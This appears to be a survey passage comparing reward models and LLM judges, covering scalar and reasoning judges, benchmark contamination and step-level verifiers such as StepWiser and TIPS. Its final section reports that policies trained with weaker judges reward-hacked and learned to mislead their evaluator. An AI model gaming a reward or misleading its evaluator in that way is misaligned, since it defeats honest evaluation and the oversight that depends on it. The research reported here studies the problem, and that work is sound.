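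J1 beats the distilled model on every test, but its lead on PPE and RM-Bench is less than two points. On those tests, general reasoning accounts for most of J1's improvement over the ordinary Llama model. J1's lead is about 14 points on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, the two tests scored by position-consistent accuracy. Part of that lead probably comes from training J1 on both orders of each response pair.

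Much of RM-R1's advantage over scalar models on RM-Bench may come from general reasoning ability. The distilled Llama, which was not trained as a judge, scores 80.8% on this benchmark, ten points above the best scalar model in RM-R1's table.

The full DeepSeek-R1 beats J1 on five of the six tests, including PPE Correctness by 3.6 points, and loses only on RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 is better on tasks without a checkable answer. The results on RewardBench's hard chat and safety pairs support this, but DeepSeek-R1 predicts the votes of Chatbot Arena users better than J1 does.

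DeepSeek also tested R1 as a judge, on 300 RewardBench examples. It scored 84.9%, slightly below the 86.0% that the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored on the full benchmark. Liu and colleagues, who ran the test, conclude that long reasoning doesn't help much with judging in general. Whitehouse and colleagues measured 90.6% for R1. The standard error with 300 examples is about two points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two R1 results. Differences in the prompt or the scoring may have contributed.

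DeepSeek-R1 was weak on safety in both tests. In DeepSeek's sample, it scored 95.6% on reasoning pairs, almost 12 points more than DeepSeek-GRM, but 73.3% on safety, almost 15 points less. Safety labels often depend on a convention about when a model should refuse a request, which a judge can learn from labelled pairs but can't work out by reasoning harder.

### What better data did for scalar models

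The scalar models in these comparisons were mostly trained on small or noisy preference datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the Bradley-Terry loss and improved the data. In the first stage, people checked labels using search engines, code execution and other language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. This stage ran for eight rounds, each focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. A second, automatic stage filtered tens of millions of public pairs and left 26 million for training.

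The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, beats the 2025 reasoning judges on every benchmark for which the paper lists both:

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | J1, 70B | RM-R1, 32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 70.6 | 66.3 | |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 75.1 | 72.9 | |
| RMB | 86.4 | 81.2 | | 69.8 |
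| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 73.4 | 60.0 | |

The gap in the JudgeBench row looks larger than it is because J1's 60.0% is position-consistent accuracy, which requires a correct judgment in both response orders, so guessing scores 25%. A scalar model's score doesn't depend on the order, so guessing scores 50%. General reasoning models still did better than the scalar model in Skywork's own comparison. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 86.2% on JudgeBench at its highest reasoning effort. The scalar model beat o3-mini on knowledge questions but was well behind on reasoning and code.

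In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The base model also matters a lot. The two Skywork models in the table are about the same size and have the same training data, but the Llama version averages 85.8% over seven benchmarks and the Qwen3 version 79.3%. This 6.5-point gap is larger than RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM.

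Better data also weakened what had been the main argument against scalar models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that because a scalar model cannot reason about the case at hand, it relies on patterns from its whole training set. If most preferred answers in that set are detailed or polite, the model rewards detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. RM-Bench can measure this bias because, at its hard level, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

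| Scalar model | Preference data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | Skywork's earlier 80,000 pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Skywork's earlier 80,000 pairs | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Skywork's 26 million pairs | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Skywork's 26 million pairs | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first row comes from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a project on removing biases from reward models, and the others come from Skywork. Both Gemma models do worse than chance when style favors the worse answer, and tripling the model's size makes no difference. A scalar model trained on the curated data is much less affected by style, even though it generates no reasoning. RM-R1 drew most of its training pairs from the same early Skywork collection as the Gemma models and still reached 79% to 84% on RM-Bench at its largest size. Reasoning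 or a stronger base model apparently made up for some of the weakness of the data.

The comparison on Qwen3 suggests that reasoning can reduce the amount of training data needed. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model by Wu and colleagues, trained on 20,000 examples, averages 84.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The Skywork scalar model on the same base averages 83.2% after training on 26 million curated pairs, 1,300 times as many. However, the reasoning model is ahead only on RM-Bench and slightly behind on the other two. None of these projects trained a reasoning judge on the 26 million pairs, so it isn't clear whether reasoning would still improve results much with that data.

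### Newer benchmarks and newer models

RewardBench 2 (2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction-following, safety and ties. In every category except ties, the judge picks the best of four answers, so random guessing scores 25%.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project, used it to compare older reward models with the company's newer Qwen3.5 models. The paper's own method involves no training. It gives the judge a folder of instructions, rubrics and checking tools, and the judge opens the parts it needs for each case.

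| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B (distilled) | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, prompted | 79.0 | 82.2 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |

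Qwen3.5-27B, which was not trained specifically for judging in this study, beats RM-R1 by 13.5 points on average, although it is slightly smaller. RM-R1 started from a model that was at least a year older, and the better starting model evidently mattered more than RM-R1's judge training. Nobody in this comparison applied RM-R1's method to Qwen3.5, so the result doesn't show that such training is useless, but it does mean that a judge can become outdated quickly. The larger Qwen3.5 model, which uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, does worse than the 27-billion-parameter one, so a larger model isn't automatically a better judge.

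The scalar model still comes close to the top of this table with a fraction of the compute. It does far worse on IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark on which judges rank answers by how well the answers follow instructions. The benchmark scores these rankings with Kendall's correlation $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. If there are no ties, a judge with correlation $\tau$ orders a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs correctly.

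| Model | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompted | 0.513 | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.456 | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 0.411 | 71% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 0.133 | 57% |
| RM-R1, 32B (Qwen2.5) | 0.052 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 0.048 | 52% |

On this benchmark, both kinds of trained reward model do little better than chance. General models from late 2025 onwards are far ahead, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, which weren't their developers' strongest models. RM-R1, which was built from the Qwen2.5 family, does about as well as a Qwen2.5 model without reward-model training, so its training seems to have added almost nothing to this skill. The Skywork model's result is more surprising, because it scored 66.2% on RewardBench 2's instruction-following cases, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.4%. Its high averages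 on older benchmarks are evidently a poor guide to its performance on a new one.

### Contamination and selection

One possible reason for such a drop is contamination, meaning that test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data. According to a table in *RewardBench 2* (2025), PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 use prompts that hadn't appeared in earlier data sets, while RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE Correctness don't. Even new prompts can end up in training data once they are published, and Liu and colleagues at Skywork gathered their pairs from more than 40 public sources.

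Skywork scored 77.3% on the Chatbot Arena votes, nine points above the best model in J1's comparison. Either disagreement among voters wasn't what kept the earlier models near 68%, or some of the benchmark's material was in the training data. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

A related problem is that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data, according to Skywork's researchers. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably improve results on other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a policy.

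The reasoning judges DeepSeek-GRM and J1 were both trained on problems from MATH, which is also the source of some pairs in PPE Correctness and RewardBench. When Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek retrained DeepSeek-GRM without the MATH data, its RewardBench accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.0%. If the data had only made the judge familiar with that type of problem, accuracy should have fallen most on the reasoning pairs. It fell by only 1.3 points there, compared with 7.9 on hard chat, so in this case the MATH data seems to have taught the judge something more general.

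Developers can also fit a judge to a benchmark by using its scores to choose among models. Whitehouse and colleagues selected J1's models by their RewardBench accuracy, and RewardBench is the only benchmark on which J1 beats DeepSeek-R1. This selection probably inflated J1's score only slightly. On about 3,000 pairs, a score of 93% has a standard error of roughly half a point. If ten equally good versions of J1 had independent errors, the highest score would overstate true accuracy by about 0.7 points on average, compared with J1's 2.7-point lead over DeepSeek-R1. But selection could reverse the order of J1 and EvalPlanner, or of any other two judges within a point of each other.

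*Skill-RM* has a subtler version of the problem because its resource folder draws partly on benchmark documentation, from which a judge can learn what the benchmark's designers count as a good answer. Chen and colleagues removed task-specific heuristics and froze the folder before testing, but the prompted Qwen3.5 model had no such folder. *Beyond Rubrics* develops its evaluation instructions on 100 cases from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 and tests on the rest. The test questions are therefore unseen, but the instructions can still adapt to the benchmark's style.

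## Can the same training produce judges of single reasoning steps?

The same training can produce judges of single steps with little change to the method. The judge reads a problem and part of a solution, reasons about the latest step, and gets a reward if its verdict on that step matches a label. Step labels are harder to get, because a known answer shows whether the final answer is right but not where the solution went wrong. StepWiser (August 2025) estimates a label for every step by sampling many continuations of the solution. TIPS (September 2026) has the judge give a verdict on every step but rewards only its verdict on the whole solution.

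### What step-level verifiers are for

A step-level verifier, also called a process reward model, has three main uses. It can show a reader where a solution first goes wrong. It can guide a search by letting the solver replace a bad step before building on it. It can also assign credit during training, so that a solver that makes a mistake in its last line isn't penalised for the correct lines before it. In the number-base problem that J4R judged, a step-level verifier should accept the algebra in answer A but reject the step where the solver stops looking for further bases.

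Most earlier verifiers output a score without reasoning. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual design, which adds a small output layer to a language model and trains the whole network on labelled steps. The verifier learns to estimate the probability that a step is good, using the same loss function as DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model.

According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), labels for individual steps usually come from people, sampled continuations of the solution, or another model acting as a judge. People judged each step for the PRM800K dataset. Math-Shepherd replaced them with a program that has a model continue the solution from a given step and checks whether any continuation reaches the known answer.

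Researchers usually test these verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for identifying the first wrong step in flawed solutions and one for finding no error in sound solutions. A verifier that is right on 40% of the flawed solutions and 80% of the sound ones scores 53, below the ordinary average of 60, and one that approves every solution scores 0.

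### How StepWiser labels a step

For *STEPWISER*, a Meta project, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first had to decide what counts as a step. Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, so the team had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, then trained the solver to mark such chunks as it writes. In one example, the new method divides a short calculation of $f(5)$ into three chunks, while splitting at blank lines gives seven pieces, the last containing only the answer. The 7-billion-parameter solver's average fell from 9.9 to 6.8 steps per solution, and its accuracy on the MATH500 test stayed at 73.3%.

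Next, the solver writes 16 continuations from the end of each chunk. The share that reaches the known answer, $\hat Q_i$, estimates the chance of success after chunk $i$. Xiong and colleagues compared three rules for turning these estimates into labels:

- The absolute rule calls a chunk good if $\hat Q_i>0$, so a single successful continuation is enough.
- The ratio rule calls it good if $\hat Q_i/\hat Q_{i-1}>\gamma$. For the 7-billion-parameter model, $\gamma$ was 0.7, so a chunk may lower the chance of success by almost 30%.
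- The effective-reward rule calls it good if $\hat Q_i+\alpha(B_i-B_{i-1})>0$, where $B_i=1-(1-\hat Q_i)^4$ is the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds. For the same model, $\alpha$ was 0.8.

Suppose the solver writes only eight continuations from just before a chunk and eight from just after it. Six succeed before the chunk and three after, so the estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The ratio is 0.5, so the ratio rule labels the chunk bad. The absolute rule labels it good because some continuations still succeed. For the effective-reward rule, $B$ falls by 0.149, from 0.996 to 0.847. The effective reward is 0.375 − 0.8 × 0.149 ≈ 0.26, so this rule also labels the chunk good.

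| Successes before, out of eight | Successes after | Absolute | Ratio | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | good | good | good |
| 6 | 3 | good | bad | good |
| 6 | 1 | good | bad | bad |
| 6 | 0 | bad | bad | bad |
| 2 | 1 | good | bad | bad |

The last row shows a weakness of both relative rules. When success is rare, one failed continuation more or less can decide the label.

Xiong and colleagues criticise the absolute rule for treating a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. With the settings above, though, both steps also count as good under the other two rules, which differ from the absolute rule only when the chance falls sharply.

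### How noisy the labels are

The ratio rule produces many wrong labels even when the chance of success is moderate. With eight continuations on each side of a chunk, the rule labels a harmless chunk bad about 10% of the time if the true chance is 0.75 both before and after it. If a chunk cuts the chance from 0.75 to 0.375, the rule labels it good about 23% of the time. With StepWiser's 16 continuations, these error rates fall to 5% and 14%.

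More continuations would help, but generating them takes a lot of computing time. Labelling solutions to 40,000 problems with the 7-billion-parameter solver took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, compared with five days for training the judge. The longer chunks reduce labelling time because fewer steps need labels.

The errors are only partly random. If the solver repairs a chunk's mistake in 10% of its continuations, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds, in which case the absolute rule labels the chunk good. On a very hard problem, where the solver succeeds in only 5% of continuations after a correct step, there is a 44% chance that all 16 fail and the correct step is labeled bad.

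### Training the judge

StepWiser's judge takes the problem, the solution so far and the new chunk as input. It writes an analysis that ends with a verdict of "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares four judgments of each chunk.

Under the absolute rule, 70% of the smaller model's chunks had a good label, so a judge could earn a high reward by approving nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues removed examples until good and bad labels were equally common. The larger judge soon gave the same verdict in all four judgments of a chunk, and training stalled after about 200 updates. The team raised GRPO's upper clipping limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, which let rare tokens gain probability faster and kept the judgments more varied.

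In one of the paper's examples, Alice plays a game with 60 boxes of pebbles and has to keep every box from becoming empty. The new chunk claims that the totals in two groups of boxes may therefore differ by at most 1. The judge correctly rejects the chunk because the condition applies to each box, not to the totals.

In another, less reassuring example, Cindy's math and science books weigh 2 pounds each. The problem's wording suggests one of each, but the solution has already counted two of each. The new chunk gives the weight of her English book as 3 pounds. The judge correctly approves this chunk, but its analysis repeats the earlier claim that she has two math books and two science books.

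### StepWiser's results

The table gives average ProcessBench scores for the judge and for classifiers that were trained on the same labels with supervised learning and output a verdict without reasoning.

| Labelling rule | Classifier, 1.5B | StepWiser, 1.5B | Classifier, 7B | StepWiser, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 27.2 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 24.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Effective reward | 29.2 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 61.9 |

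StepWiser scores highest in every row. The paper's appendix gives slightly different scores for the larger classifiers, between 38.7 and 40.9, but StepWiser would still lead by at least 12 points. Taking a majority vote over eight judgments raises StepWiser's scores at 7 billion parameters by 1.3 to 2.2 points.

In Xiong and colleagues' results, the relative rules are consistently better only for the larger StepWiser, although the team writes that they are better at all model sizes and in all tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter StepWiser scores slightly lower with the effective-reward rule than with the absolute rule, and classifiers score lowest with the ratio rule at both sizes.

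The ablations, all with the ratio rule, separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning:

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, verdict only | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 23.1 | |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| Same, without balanced labels | | 47.9 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the smaller model's gain, and reasoning adds only 1.9 points. For the larger model, each adds about 12 points. A stronger model presumably writes correct analyses more often, so it gains more from writing them.

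The supervised judge with reasoning was trained on a fixed set of judgments whose verdicts matched the labels. It did no better than a classifier, and its training loss soon stopped falling. Xiong and colleagues conclude that offline training is insufficient. But they report this judge's score only for the smaller model, and training on judgments from a stronger teacher might have worked better.

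Without balanced labels, the larger judge approved too much. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it passed 95.5% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 42.5% of the flawed ones. With balanced labels, the figures were 80.0% and 66.5%.

Dividing solutions with StepWiser's method instead of at blank lines also raised the smaller judge's score, from 32.4 to 36.1 with the absolute rule and from 31.0 to 36.2 with the ratio rule. Classifiers gained little or nothing.

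### Using the judge in search and data selection

During search, the solver writes one chunk at a time. If the judge rejects a chunk, the solver deletes it and tries again, up to five times. The table gives the average accuracy with the ratio rule on MATH500 and 1,000 other problems.

| Search | Solver, 1.5B | Solver, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 57.4 |
| With the classifier | 35.2 | 61.3 |
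| With StepWiser | 36.9 | 63.3 |

StepWiser leads the classifier by about two points, a much smaller lead than on ProcessBench. It also rejects more. On MATH500, the smaller solver deletes about 885 tokens for every 596 it keeps with StepWiser, compared with 476 deleted with the classifier. These counts exclude the tokens the judge writes. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote over several complete solutions, which could use the same amount of computation without a judge.

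For data selection, the solver writes several solutions to each problem, and the judge scores the chunks of those with the right answer and chooses among them by average score. The solver then trains on the chosen solutions. Its average accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0% with StepWiser's best version, compared with 61.9% with the best classifier and 60.9% when the team checked only final answers. The standard error of each average is about 1.2 points, so StepWiser's lead over the classifier could be due to chance.

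### Does a lower chance of success mean that a step is wrong?

The ratio rule's labels often match whether a step contains an error, but the rule can also label a valid step bad or a flawed step good. Suppose a solver has to find the probability of at least one six in four throws of a die. The short way is to subtract the probability of no sixes from 1. The solver instead decides to add up the probabilities of exactly one, two, three and four sixes. This is valid but takes more arithmetic, so the chance of success might fall from 90% to 50%. The ratio rule would label this step bad, although StepWiser's prompt instructs the judge to look for explicit errors and the step has none.

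The opposite happens when a solver writes 7 × 8 = 54 in a side calculation that it never uses. The step is wrong, but it doesn't change the chance of success. The label also depends on which solver continues the solution, because a stronger solver will repair mistakes that a weaker one builds on.

Which quantity matters depends on the use. In a search, it makes sense to reject the case-by-case approach if this solver is likely to get lost in it. But a teacher marking a student's work needs to know whether the step is wrong. Credit assignment is closer to search, since training should favour steps that make success more likely. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) points out that researchers use the term "process reward model" for both kinds of verifier.

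ProcessBench measures correctness, and StepWiser did well on it after training on changes in the chance of success, so the two measures must usually agree. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often they differ. The team observed that many steps with a chance of success above zero were wrong, and switched to a ratio rule with a threshold of 0.8. They then had another model, QwQ-32B, check each step with written analysis and code, and discarded every solution in which the two methods disagreed on any step, which removed about 51% of the data. If a typical solution had seven steps and the disagreements were independent, the methods would have disagreed on about 10% of the steps. Some of these disagreements will come from QwQ-32B's mistakes or sampling noise. *R-PRM* (2025), another project on reasoning verifiers, also notes that labels from continuations take a lot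 of computation and introduce bias and noise.

### Rewarding only the verdict on the whole solution

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a judge without step labels. Their method, TIPS, shows the judge a complete solution divided into numbered paragraphs. The judge reasons, labels every paragraph as right or wrong, and then states whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if this last statement is right and 0 otherwise, and its paragraph labels aren't checked during training.

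The idea came from the outputs of untrained models. When asked about a solution that claims $0^{(5^{6431564})}=1$, Qwen3-4B went through the paragraphs in turn. It identified the error, which was applying the rule for an exponent of 0 when 0 was the base, and concluded that the answer was wrong. A judgment that finds the faulty paragraph is more likely to end with the right verdict. GRPO then reinforces the whole judgment, including the paragraph labels, so accurate labels should become more common along with accurate verdicts.

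Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality from information theory. Let $Z$ be the judge's reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the final answer is correct, and $R$ what the model has worked out before it starts to write. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the step labels. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the final answer before any reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for a judge that errs with probability $P_e$, and the last term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given which steps are right. Suppose both answers are equally likely before reasoning (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time after reasoning (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave little uncertainty about the answer (0.1 bits). The reasoning must then carry at least 0.43 bits about the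 steps.

This guarantee is weak. The right side of the inequality is at most one bit, because the final answer is either correct or not. One bit is enough to indicate that some step is wrong, but finding the first error among ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. A judge could satisfy the inequality without locating any error, by solving the problem itself and comparing the final answers. Good step labels therefore depend on the model already tending to check solutions step by step.

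The experiments fit this reading. Fan and colleagues trained on only 3,200 solutions with known outcomes, and measured ProcessBench scores before and after:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |

The trained thinking model beat GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which were only prompted, but it did not beat OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). The same training raised the instruct model's score by only 0.7 points when that model had to give labels without reasoning.

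The method partly failed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge quickly got better at predicting whether the final answer was correct, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. A version of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures. The Instruct model apparently learned a shortcut to the verdict. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judgments start to get shorter.

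Better problem solving doesn't explain the gains. The instruct model solved 53.3% of the problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, both before and after TIPS. When the team instead used reinforcement learning to train it as a solver, its AIME score rose to 55.8% and its ProcessBench score fell by a point.

Two annotators also checked 60 of the instruct model's judgments. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 of them, but in nine of those, nearly one in five, its explanation was wrong.

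When a model uses tools or searches for information, the correctness of individual steps is less closely tied to the outcome. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case no single step is clearly wrong. On AgentProcessBench, which covers such tasks, TIPS raised the average accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points.

### Supervised verifiers and a verifier without labels

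Supervised training can also produce verifiers that reason. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) sampled judgments from QwQ-32B-Preview and kept 1,000 in which every step verdict agreed with the human labels in PRM800K. The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, used about 8,000 step labels and beat a classifier trained from the same base model on 712,000 labels by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Much of the training's effect was to make the judge finish its evaluation. Without this training, reasoning models often got stuck in loops, ran out of tokens, or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Khalifa and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning to keep the method simple and efficient.

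GenPRM learned from the analyses and code that QwQ-32B wrote for the 23,000 examples left after filtering. It runs code before judging a step, so it can check a calculation instead of repeating it in words. *VRPRM* (2025) combines the two approaches for problems with images, training first on written judgments and then with reinforcement learning on step labels.

Gadetsky and colleagues use reinforcement learning without labels or known answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to each sign. If the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the score for a first error at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.10 for step 1 and 0.18 each for step 3 and for no error. The model scores about 13 solutions together so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones.

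The verifier, uPRM, learns to choose error positions with high joint scores. This reward has a trivial solution, because the language model also gives high scores to marking every solution wrong at the first step, or marking none wrong. The reward therefore includes a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the choices are "first step" or "no error". uPRM averages 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model scoring each solution separately. It doesn't write out any reasoning, so it is closer to a classical classifier than to StepWiser.

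The following scores come from Fan and colleagues, except those for StepWiser and uPRM, which come from their own developers:

| Verifier | Source of the labels | Writes reasoning | Reinforcement learning | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math classifier, 7B | People | No | No | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | People | Yes | No | 59.1 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Continuations, checked by QwQ-32B | Yes | No | 77.6 |
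| StepWiser, 7B | Continuations | Yes | Yes | 61.9 |
| TIPS, 4B (thinking) | Final answers | Yes | Yes | 85.2 |
| uPRM, 14B | None | No | Yes | 48 |

The table can't be used to rank the training methods because the base models differ too much. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.8 with only a prompt, higher than StepWiser, which was trained from the older Qwen2.5.

This matters for whether step labels are worth producing. Xiong and colleagues compared StepWiser with RL-TANGO, a Qwen2.5 judge that evaluates every step but is rewarded only for the final verdict. RL-TANGO scored 43.9, and they concluded that labels for every step provide a much richer signal. TIPS later did far better with the same kind of reward on newer models, but became unstable on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Step labels may therefore be most useful for models that don't already check solutions carefully. Training one base model with and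 without step labels, on the same solutions, would test this. The nearest comparison in the TIPS paper is a Qwen3-4B classifier trained on labels from continuations. It scored 61.7, but it doesn't reason, so it differs from TIPS in more than its labels.

A large gain on ProcessBench also does little to help a model choose among finished solutions. When Fan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Thinking to pick the best of eight solutions, accuracy was 72.8% before TIPS and 73.3% after it, although the model's ProcessBench score had risen by almost 25 points. A majority vote reached 67.8%, and a perfect choice would have reached 78.1%. Gadetsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with eight solutions. uPRM reached 60.1%, and nine supervised verifiers all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, far below the 69.1% that a perfect choice would give. A verifier can often pick the right solution without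 finding the exact step where the others fail.

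## Does a better judge train a better model?

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of labelled answers does not reliably train a better model. Raychev and colleagues found that the ranking of their judges often reversed when the judges were used to train a writing model. In a more recent test, judges that agreed about equally well with the same evaluator trained policies that the evaluator scored very differently. The highest-scoring policies had learned to mislead the evaluator.

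### What training does to a judge's mistakes

A benchmark measures how often a judge is right about answers that other models wrote in advance. During training, the policy writes the answers, and it changes in response to the judge's scores.

Suppose one answer in a thousand has some feature that makes the judge rate it far too highly. This would barely affect the judge's accuracy on a benchmark. But in a GRPO group of eight, if the other seven answers all get the same lower score, the overrated one gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible. Training then makes such answers more likely, so they appear in more groups and are rewarded more often. Eventually most of the policy's answers may have the feature, even though the judge's benchmark accuracy hasn't changed.

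The judge was also trained on other models' answers, and the policy's answers become less like those as the policy trains. In GRPO, the judge also compares several answers from the same model that may differ only slightly, whereas benchmarks often pair a right answer with a wrong one.

### A test with one model as the final evaluator

The papers on DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and J1 concentrate on fixed benchmarks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Meta and Yale University project, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested how well such judges work as rewards. They used OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which they call the gold-standard judge, both to label the judges' training data and to grade the finished policies.

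It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models on these scores in two ways. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by supervised training to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO. If the label was $s$ and the judge's score was $\hat s$, the reward was

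$$r=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if the score was invalid. For a label of 8, a score of 7 earns 0.99 and a score of 2 earns 0.56. The reinforcement learning stage mainly improved the format, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%. The study is therefore more a test of imitated reasoning than of reinforcement learning for judges.

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained with GRPO on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not trained on. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives a 50% probability to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 6, the reward is 7.1. This weighting lets answers that would tie on a whole-number scale receive different rewards. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 A100 processors, half of which ran the reasoning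 judge.

Most policies ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b on 1,000 held-out prompts were very different. With non-reasoning judges, those scores rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

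### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares these scores with how well the policies performed.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
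| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitates low-effort reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, imitates medium-effort reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
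| 4B, imitates high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B, imitates high-effort reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | High at the end |

In these results, a judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers is a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics has the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated high-effort reasoning agrees less, yet policies trained with it scored much higher.

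The two 8-billion-parameter judges at 86.0 have identical scores of 85.99 in the paper, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison at 4 billion parameters doesn't depend on those scores. At that size, imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before GRPO raised agreement by less than a point but changed the outcome for the policies.

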